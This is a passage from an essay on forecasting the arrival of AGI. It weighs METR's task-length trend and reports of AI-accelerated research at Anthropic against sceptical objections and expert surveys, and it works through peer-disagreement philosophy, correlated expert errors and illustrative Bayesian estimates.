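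In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers with deep new insights going into a basement and writing an AI that could reprogram itself. He thought economic output might plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, which have since proved central to AI progress.

Garfinkel concludes that Yudkowsky tends to express dramatic views with too much confidence, and that people shouldn't defer to him more than to any other smart person who has spent a lot of time on AI risk. Garfinkel admits that he cherry-picked the examples and that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. Yudkowsky has also disowned his earliest work. Others replied that anyone who makes many bold claims will be visibly wrong about some of them, while a cautious person who never says anything checkable won't be.

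This review is a good reason to discount Yudkowsky's probabilities. It has less bearing on his arguments, because whether experts sound the same two years before a breakthrough as they do fifty years before doesn't depend on who raised the question. A poor record matters most when an argument relies on the author's judgement at some step readers can't check. The same applies to sceptics, including the superforecasters who put the chance of Olympiad gold at 2.3% before AI achieved it.

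### The case that AGI is near

The best-known evidence for near-term AGI is the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, called the 50% time horizon. It is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a 40-hour horizon may need only an hour to do a task that takes a person 40 hours.

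METR, which devised the measure, first times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve gives the chance of success as

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

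In the original paper, OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* calculates that the horizon is now growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), up from threefold before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months).

METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also says that the length of the tasks models can finish is still doubling about every 3.6 months.

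The trend doesn't seem to depend on a few odd tasks. When METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a revised set of tasks, most results fell within the earlier margins of error. But METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that all the original tasks involved software engineering or research. Most of them took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), so they became less useful as models improved. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 16 hours or more and warned that higher figures would be unreliable.

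Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists do each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. The November update includes much longer tasks, but Newsroom America describes their human times as estimates. The version of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

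AI could also speed up the research that produces better AI. METR spent eleven weeks investigating this inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, METR found that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with much uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

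People still direct this research and mostly use AI as an assistant. But The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding of "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". In METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold in mid-July.

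An outside review is better evidence than a company's own announcement, but most of the measurements still came from Anthropic. The company used its own version of a progress index designed by Epoch AI, and it supplied the scores of unreleased models. It also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing this evidence would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but without the evidence readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

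Infobae also reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it is. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but cautioned that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

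In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says that a naive extrapolation puts AI that can develop its own successors less than a year away. He gives a cause, and the extrapolation can be tested, because it will have failed if people are still essential to AI research at the end of 2027.

### The case that AGI is far off

Many objections to near-term AGI concern abilities that people use at work but that benchmarks rarely measure, such as learning on the job. Training sets a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these normally stay fixed after release. The model can use any text in its input, including notes from earlier sessions, but six months on a job doesn't improve its parameters the way it improves an employee's skills.

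Companies may find ways around this, perhaps by giving models better notes or regularly retraining them on records of their work. The objection could then become much weaker, even if nobody builds a model that learns as people do.

Another objection is that models learn inefficiently. A well-read adult has encountered perhaps a few hundred million words, whereas companies train language models on trillions. When a task has plenty of examples, a company can train a model once and run many copies, so the inefficiency matters mainly for rare problems and for tasks where each attempt takes months and nobody can easily judge the result.

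Models may also be too unreliable for long work. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of a task, and completes 40-hour tasks half the time. It would then complete 13-hour tasks 80% of the time, but only tasks of about 35 minutes 99% of the time. In practice the chance of a fatal mistake varies, and a person or another program can catch some mistakes. Still, a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean that an employer could safely give the model a week's work.

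Long work is often messy too. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A sceptic could answer Yudkowsky's question by predicting that, before November 2028, no AI will design a test that METR's staff find useful. That would be a bold prediction, because designing a useful test is a modest feat compared with AGI.

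In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's trend implied.

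This is probably the best recent evidence against extrapolating METR's trend. But it covers only four months, and staff may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. Naam also used little if any data from Anthropic, which he says has published less detail.

Large productivity gains for individual workers may have a smaller effect on a company's output. In informal polls reported by The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. But METR estimated that the company's progress had only doubled. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, so the employees' figure may be much too high. Still, both figures could be roughly right if AI helps with only part of the work.

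Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can do 55 days of the work 12 times as fast but can't help with the other 45. The project now takes about 50 days, so the company moves about twice as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 45 days. The company could go much faster only if AI took over some of the remaining work, which may be the part that depends most on judgement.

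Recent results count against some other sceptical claims. In 2025, sceptics argued that language models were bad at multi-step computer tasks and wouldn't improve quickly, because companies had little data to train them on. Models can now finish software tasks that take a person days. Some sceptics also thought progress was running out, which is hard to reconcile with METR's findings at Anthropic. People who took rapid progress seriously were surprised too. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up the work by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

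Someone who accepts all the remaining objections still has to estimate how long it will take to solve the problems they raise. OpenAI introduced its first GPT model in 2018, when few people expected much from the method, and seven years later language models were solving Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. If AGI needs a new method, that method might develop just as quickly, and it would start with far more computing power and many more researchers. But language models hadn't reached AGI after those seven years, so their progress doesn't show that a new method would reach it in that time.

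### Extending the trend to a year's work

METR's trend becomes an argument for near-term AGI when someone extends it to much longer tasks, such as a year of full-time work, which is about 2,000 hours. A model's horizon would have to grow 125-fold to go from 16 hours to 2,000. That is about seven doublings, which would take about 28 months at four months per doubling, or 49 months at seven.

| Starting point | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At four months each | At seven months each |
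|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success, May 2026 | 7.0 | 28 months (September 2028) | 49 months (June 2030) |
| 40 hours at 50% success, November 2026 | 5.6 | 23 months (October 2028) | 40 months (March 2030) |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success, May 2026 | 9.3 | 37 months (June 2029) | 65 months (October 2031) |

The second row uses the reported working week, and the third uses METR's 80% figure for the Mythos preview. Starting from the newer figure makes little difference to the dates, but requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays them by nine to sixteen months.

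Anyone who relies on this calculation can say what would refute it. If the horizon starts at 40 hours in November 2026, it should pass 2,500 hours by November 2028 with a doubling time of four months, or 400 hours with a doubling time of seven months. If it is still below 160 hours by then, it will have taken more than a year to double, and both versions will be wrong.

The calculation assumes several things:

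- The doubling time stays the same. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Limits on total spending could slow it as well, whereas AI's contribution to research could speed it up.
- Each doubling is equally hard. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale measures AI capability in equal steps, as a thermometer measures heat. Going from 1,000 hours to 2,000 may be easy if people can divide long tasks into short ones, or very hard if long tasks need abilities that short ones don't.
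- The human times are accurate. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last a year would take 100 years of work, so researchers will have to rely on estimates.
- The level of success is high enough. Under the constant-risk example above, requiring 99% instead of 50% adds about six doublings, or two years at four months each.
- Success on tasks with clear answers carries over to work without them. METR's judgement tests and Naam's comparison both suggest that much of it doesn't yet.
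- Task length measures what AGI requires. A model could complete a year-long programming project yet still be unable to learn a new job, teach a class or judge which project is worth doing. On the other hand, AI might become good enough at research to find the missing methods well before it can complete a year-long task, in which case AGI could arrive sooner than the table implies.

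## Combining expert opinion with the argument

Many experts who expect AGI to take decades presumably know about METR's trend and aren't persuaded by it. Someone who finds the trend convincing could keep their own probability, adopt the experts', or settle on something in between. Philosophers debate this choice in work on peer disagreement, where a peer is someone equally well informed and equally good at judging the question.

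### The case for moving towards others

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that people should give their own view no more weight than that of any one peer, and should nearly always adopt the consensus of the experts. In its main example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. After they have discussed everything they know about one tree, Adam is 80% sure that it is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. An onlooker who knows only this should say 60%, because he has no reason to favour either. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too. Adam's 80% already reflects his reasons, so giving them extra weight would count them twice.

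A common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the truth, so lower scores are better. If the tree is an oak, Adam scores 0.04 and Beatrice 0.36, an average of 0.20, while the midpoint forecast of 60% scores 0.16. If it isn't an oak, they score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while the midpoint scores 0.36. The midpoint beats their average score by 0.04 either way. But it never beats the closer of the two forecasts, so anyone who could tell in advance which one that was would do better to use it. The midpoint of the tournament's two forecasts of Olympiad gold, about 5.5%, would have beaten the superforecasters' 2.3% but not the domain experts' 8.6%.

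In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends giving a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own by considering the alternative. Two friends who are equally good at judging horse races watch a close finish. One is confident that Horse A won, and the other is just as confident that Horse B did. Suppose the first friend, knowing that they disagree, could reasonably be 70% sure of being right. The disagreement alone would then be evidence that this friend is the better judge. After enough such races, the friend could claim to be a far better judge without ever learning who won, which Elga considers absurd.

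David Christensen, another philosopher who favours moving towards the views of peers, adds that people should assess someone's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute. Someone who expects AGI soon therefore can't dismiss a researcher's judgement just for doubting it.

Elga also considers advisers who know more than oneself. Let *P* be a person's own probabilities and *P′* the adviser's. Someone who defers completely to the adviser about a claim *H* follows the rule

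*P*(*H*, given that the adviser has *P′*) = *P′*(*H*).

Adopting an adviser's probability goes wrong if the person knows something relevant, *X*, that the adviser doesn't. Elga imagines that he has secretly seeded the clouds, and that a weather forecaster who doesn't know this gives rain a 5% chance. He should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, which is *P′*(*H*, given *X*).

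The same correction applies to old surveys. The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024 had not seen the models of 2025 and 2026. Someone who fully trusts their judgement should estimate what date they would give today, rather than adopt their date of 2042. Lewis similarly advises anyone who thinks they have evidence the experts have missed to predict how far it would change the experts' view, and then to reduce that estimate, because people tend to overrate their own discoveries. He also describes a way to test the prediction. A dissenter and a sceptic hire an expert to read the dissenter's argument. The sceptic pays the fee if the expert changes their mind, and otherwise the dissenter pays it.

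Elga argues that the equal weight view doesn't require people to suspend judgement on almost every controversial question, because opponents on such questions usually disagree about many related matters too, and so never regarded each other as peers. This is probably true of AGI, since people who expect it soon and people who expect it late often also disagree about what benchmarks measure and what language models understand. They may therefore be able to keep their views, but a layperson with no views on the related matters can't use this defence.

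### The case for judging the evidence

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, agrees that if two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, neither owner should trust their own more. But he argues that opinions can differ from thermometer readings, because a person can assess evidence well or badly. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%, and one person correctly says 20% while a peer misjudges it and says 80%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, however clearly the evidence supports 20%. Kelly thinks each should instead believe what the total evidence supports, including both the original facts and the peer's disagreement, so the person who said 20% should move less than the other. Stewart Cohen, in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, calls Kelly's challenge ingenious but still thinks something close to equal weight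 must be correct.

In early 1939, Fermi and Szilard disagreed about whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Fermi thought there was a 10% chance that it did. Szilard never gave a number, but suppose he would have said 70%. If each man gave the other's estimate the same weight as his own, both would move to 40%. On Kelly's view, how far Fermi should have moved depends on how good Szilard's reasons were. Szilard expected the fragments of a uranium nucleus to have neutrons to spare, because heavy nuclei have proportionally more neutrons than lighter ones. If that was a strong reason, Fermi should have moved most of the way to 70%.

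Kelly's view gives a better answer here, but only to someone who can judge the physics. Szilard also had reasons for his earlier suspicions about beryllium and then indium, and both proved wrong. A layperson in 1939 who heard two excellent physicists disagree could hardly have reached a better estimate than 40%.

Yudkowsky attacks modesty more broadly in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He recommends spending most of one's time on the question itself and much less on judging who is reliable. In the chapter *Inadequacy and modesty*, he sides with critics who thought the Bank of Japan was making an obvious mistake. A modest person would instead look for reasons the bank might be wiser than it looked, such as Japan's ageing population or its large debt.

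Yudkowsky's main objection is that modest people throw away information about themselves. They reason that many people wrongly think their own judgement is above average, so they should assume theirs is only average. He compares this to sleep. People who are dreaming usually believe they are awake, and people spend about a third of their lives asleep. By the same reasoning, everyone should think there is a 33% chance they are asleep now. They don't, because they can use the details of their experience, even though a dreamer might claim to have the same details. Likewise, he argues, a person who has studied a subject and practised forecasting should take that into account, even though a crank could make the same claim.

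Lewis would accept some of this, since he gives more weight to superforecasters and other people with good records. He and Yudkowsky disagree about what to do when nobody has a record, as is the case for most forecasts of AGI. Yudkowsky would let people rely on their own assessment of how well they reason, and Lewis would not.

Yudkowsky's approach has both succeeded and failed in the history of technology. Szilard reasoned from a mechanism instead of deferring to Rutherford, and he was right that a chain reaction was possible. Yudkowsky also reasoned from mechanisms in his failed forecast about nanotechnology. Lewis's impression, which he doesn't support with a count, is that the best-known contrarians are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than right. If he is correct, a good contrarian's dissent should lower our confidence in the consensus but not convince us that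 it is wrong.

Yudkowsky knows that his approach is easy to abuse. In *Living in an inadequate world* he warns that a careless person will always find some reason to dismiss physicists as part of a broken academic system. If someone would make that accusation whether or not the experts were competent, it isn't evidence against them. Lewis asks anyone who points out the experts' biases, "How are you better?" A poor forecasting record among AI researchers doesn't show that a critic with no record would forecast better.

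The philosopher Brian Weatherson points out that philosophers disagree about the equal weight view itself, which is a problem for Lewis's position. Lewis admits that most of the people he would normally defer to on this subject reject modesty as strong as his, so by his own rule he should give it up. He exempts modesty from the rule and concedes that the exception is inelegant.

### Choosing whom to defer to

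Lewis recommends finding the people best placed to answer a question, but admits that this can be hard. He imagines someone in the early 1940s who wants to know whether explosives will soon become vastly more powerful. Experts on explosives would probably have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. President Truman recalled his adviser Admiral William Leahy telling him in 1945, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off.

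One solution is to split the question and defer to different people on each part. Lewis gives the example of space travel. Astronomers and rocket engineers agreed on the acceleration a spacecraft would need, but the astronomers had no special knowledge of whether anyone could produce it, so people should have listened to the engineers on that part. For AGI, a layperson might ask AI researchers what current systems lack and ask people who build power stations how fast computing can grow. Someone still has to decide how the parts fit together, which takes some judgement about AI.

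Lewis also suggests looking at what happens when groups of experts talk to each other. If some explosives experts had met the physicists and come away convinced, that would have been a good sign that the physicists knew more. The judgement of a third party with access to both sides also helps. The American and German governments, for example, took the physicists seriously enough to start bomb programmes. METR was in a somewhat similar position when it investigated Anthropic from the inside and concluded that progress there really had sped up.

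### What the best-informed people know

Yudkowsky argues that a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know. This is a problem for surveys, which mostly measure what the typical expert knows. *Failures in technology forecasting* quotes his example of the first nuclear reactor. While it was running in a squash court in Chicago, physicists outside the project probably still felt that nuclear energy was fifty years away.

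A survey might reveal little of what a few experts know. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 researchers have seen an unpublished result that makes AGI likely within ten years. They put the chance of AGI in that time at 80%, and the other 980 put it at 10%. Even if everyone answered honestly, the average would be 11.4% and the median 10%, so anyone reading the survey would see almost no sign of the result. If their employer forbade the 20 to take part, the survey would show no sign of it.

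This argument shows that a survey can miss important information, but not that such information exists. Insiders have also been too optimistic, as Simon and Minsky were about AI and Fermi and Szilard were about uranium and water. People who join a project usually believe in it already, and they see its successes up close.

Suppose the staff of leading companies would say "soon" 90% of the time if AGI were within ten years, and 60% of the time if it weren't. These invented figures give a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so hearing "soon" raises a 10% chance of AGI within ten years to only 14%. Insiders' claims are more informative when they would be much less likely to make them if they were false. For example, a researcher who correctly predicts a particular task that the next model will do has shown some knowledge that outsiders lacked.

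### Why a thousand experts are not a thousand pieces of evidence

Averaging many guesses works well when people make different mistakes. If their errors are independent, the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. Lewis notes that averaging 100 independent guesses leaves about a tenth of the error of a single guess.

AI researchers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because they read the same papers and answer the same survey question. Suppose that *n* experts are equally accurate, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*. If the variance of one expert's error is *v*, the variance of the average error is

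*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

With *m* independent experts it would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For 1,000 experts whose errors correlate at 0.3, this is 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3.

| Number of experts | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
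| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

However many experts take part, the effective number of opinions can't exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. If *r* is 0.3, increasing a survey from 100 people to 1,000 adds almost nothing. Asking a second group whose mistakes have different causes would help much more. If their errors were also correlated at 0.3 with each other but unrelated to the first group's, even ten people would add 2.7 effective opinions.

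Nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts of AGI, so the 0.3 is only an illustration, but existing evidence suggests that the correlation isn't small. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress on all four questions that had resolved. Optimists share assumptions too. Fisher and Severini trace many predictions of a technological transformation to the belief that progress keeps accelerating. The historian Henry Adams, who held an early version of this belief, extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that by 2025 the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity".

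Correlation also limits how much doubt can accumulate. Suppose one researcher's doubt has a likelihood ratio of 0.8. If 1,000 researchers doubted independently, the combined ratio would be 0.8 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is so close to zero that no evidence about AI could ever outweigh it. With 3.3 effective opinions, it is about 0.48. (This is only a rule of thumb, because the formula strictly applies to averages.)

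Deference makes errors more correlated. In another of Lewis's examples, Beatrice hears Adam's estimate of 80%, moves from 40% to 60%, and announces only the 60%. Charlie, who also thinks 40%, averages 80%, 60% and 40%. He gets 60% rather than 53%, the average of their original views, because he has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* reports a similar effect in unpublished simulations of a crowd guessing a cow's weight one after another. The more each person deferred to the average so far, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight.

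Lewis therefore wants people to keep two probabilities, one "by my lights" and one "all things considered", and to report the first so that people can combine each other's estimates. Readers of a survey usually can't tell which one the respondents gave.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

The three researchers in an earlier example gave AGI a 60%, 10% and 5% chance of arriving by 2036. The mean of their estimates is 25%. Another method is to average the log-odds (the logarithms of the odds), which is equivalent to multiplying the three odds together and taking the cube root. The odds are 1.5, 0.111 and 0.053, and their product is 0.0088. The cube root is 0.206, which converts to a probability of 17%.

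The methods differ most when somebody is very confident. If the third researcher had said 0.1% instead of 5%, the mean would have fallen only slightly, to 23%, but averaging the log-odds would have given 5%. If that researcher had said zero, the log-odds average would have given zero, whatever the other two said.

The choice between averaging the probabilities and averaging the log-odds depends partly on why somebody gives an extreme answer. If one of the three researchers has the right probability and each is equally likely to be that person, the mean probability is correct. If a researcher who says 0.1% has strong evidence that the others lack, averaging the log-odds makes better use of that evidence. Extreme AGI forecasts may just reflect temperament, which is a reason not to let one person's near-certainty decide the result.

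Neither method works well when people hold different pieces of evidence. Lewis gives an example from the computer scientist Hal Finney. Two people try to judge whether two tossed coins are both heads, but each can see only one coin. Both see heads, so both say 50%. Any average of their answers is 50%, but once they hear each other's answers they should be certain, because anyone who had seen tails would have said zero. The example applies less to experts who rely on the same public evidence. It may apply more to an academic and a company researcher who has seen unreleased models, and talking to each other would help them more than averaging their estimates.

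### A worked estimate

Someone who wants a single probability can start with a base rate and multiply its odds by a likelihood ratio for each kind of evidence. Laplace's rule gives a 12.3% chance of AGI within ten years, which is odds of 10 to 71, or 0.141. If experts are half as likely to express their present doubts when AGI is that close as when it isn't, the ratio for their scepticism is 0.5. If the inside-view evidence, such as METR's trend and the acceleration at Anthropic, is four times as probable when AGI is that close as when it isn't, its ratio is 4. The new odds would then be 0.141 × 0.5 × 4, or 0.282, which is a probability of 0.282/1.282, or 22%.

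If the experts are only as informative as the weak panel described at the start (a ratio of 0.85), the result is 32%. Starting from the 2.6% implied by Davidson's central assumption gives 5% and 8%. All the likelihood ratios here are invented. The table also shows the results if the inside-view evidence is worthless (a ratio of 1) or strong (10).

| Starting chance | Ratio for expert doubt | Inside-view ratio of 1 | Inside-view ratio of 4 | Inside-view ratio of 10 |
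|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3% | 0.5 | 7% | 22% | 41% |
| 12.3% | 0.85 | 11% | 32% | 54% |
| 2.6% | 0.5 | 1% | 5% | 12% |
| 2.6% | 0.85 | 2% | 8% | 19% |

The starting probability matters more here than the weight given to experts. Changing the factor for expert opinion from 0.5 to 0.85 multiplies the odds by 1.7, whereas changing the starting probability from 2.6% to 12.3% multiplies them by about 5. The strength of the inside-view evidence can matter even more, so when two people disagree about near-term AGI, how much they trust AI researchers may be the smallest of their differences.

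The same calculation can show how strong inside-view evidence must be to give an even chance of AGI within ten years. Someone who starts at 2.6% and assigns expert doubt a likelihood ratio of 0.5 needs evidence with a ratio of about 74. Someone who starts at 12.3% needs a ratio of about 14. Anyone who thinks AGI will probably arrive by then should be able to explain why current progress would be that much less likely if AGI were further away.

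In the lower rows, a ratio of 0.5 reduces the estimate of someone who starts at 2.6%. Hearing from the experts should raise that estimate, since the 2023 survey implies roughly a 28% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2036. The ratio suits a listener who knows only that most experts doubt AGI is near, while one who knows the experts' number can average it with their own.

Someone who starts at 2.6% and multiplies the odds by 4 for the inside-view evidence reaches 10%. Averaging this with the experts' 28% in log-odds gives 17%. Starting from 12.3% gives 36% before averaging and 32% afterwards. The gap between 17% and 32% is smaller than the gap between 5% and 22%, and giving the experts more than half the weight would narrow it further.

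### Counting the evidence once

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each one measures what the evidence adds to everything already counted. Suppose experts start at 5%, look at AI's recent progress, assign it a likelihood ratio of 4, and report 17%. If a layperson adopts their 17%, reads about the same progress and multiplies by 4 again, the result is 46%, and nearly all of that increase comes from counting the same evidence twice.

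The layperson should instead adjust the experts' forecast only for developments since the survey, and only to the extent that those would have surprised the experts. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 surely expected AI to improve over the next two years. If it had improved as they expected, their forecast would need little change, and only faster or slower progress would be a reason to revise it.

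Alexander's worry about double counting implies that doubt based only on the field's seventy years of failure should barely change the 2.6% figure, which already accounts for that record. But a researcher who has found a specific obstacle provides new evidence. This is another reason to ask experts why they are sceptical, even if one can't fully assess their answers.

Averaging is safer when two people have used the same evidence. The average of their probabilities lies between the two, so it can't count that evidence twice. But averaging loses whatever could be gained from combining evidence that only one of them has.

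### From a probability to a decision

*Failures in technology forecasting* reports that Rabi told Fermi a 10% chance wasn't remote if people might die of it. Rabi said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor told him there was a remote possibility that he would die, and it was 10%, he would get excited about it. He wasn't disputing Fermi's estimate. A 10% chance is high enough to justify precautions, even though it is low enough to bet against.

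Ord relies on the same distinction when he remarks that scientists' doubts are a reason for scepticism, but not for betting lives. When one mistake would waste some money and the opposite mistake would kill people, the decision shouldn't depend only on which outcome is more probable.

The exact probability of AGI matters for some decisions and not for others. Suppose AGI within ten years would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a precaution would halve that chance. If *p* is the probability of AGI within ten years, the precaution prevents a disaster with probability *p* × 0.1 × 0.5. If people regard the disaster as 1,000 times as bad as the precaution's downsides, the precaution is worthwhile when *p* is above 2%. Someone at 5% and someone at 22% should then both support it, and they have no practical reason to settle their disagreement. If the disaster is only 200 times as bad,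 the precaution is worthwhile when *p* is above 10%, so only the person at 22% should support it. All these figures are invented, and the chance that a precaution works is often the hardest to estimate.

Critics object that this kind of reasoning can justify anything. Someone can multiply the harm of an enormous disaster by a small probability and demand action, and nobody can prove the probability wrong. If one person gives AGI a 2% chance within a decade and another gives it 0.002%, ten years without AGI will favour the second estimate by a factor of only 1.02. Lewis faces a version of this problem with religion. He thinks there is about a 10% chance that God exists, and Carl Shulman suggested to him that this should change his behaviour, perhaps by leading him to study theology in the hope of finding infinite value.

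The objection is strong against probabilities with no basis, but weaker against the estimates above, most of which are between 1% and 30%. People routinely insure their homes against events less likely than that. The method also must not give a similar probability to every imaginable disaster. Davidson's method comes closer to meeting this condition because it applies only to goals that a serious research field is pursuing. One can also check a forecaster's calibration across many such predictions.

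Even a reasonable probability doesn't justify every precaution. A measure that delays AI may also delay medical treatments or give a less careful developer an advantage, and the probabilities of those outcomes matter too. On theology, Lewis replied that almost no believers recommend what Shulman suggested, so he defers to them about what to do as well as what is true. The same approach to AI would mean asking experts which precautions they support as well as when they expect AGI. In the survey Sandle reported, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.
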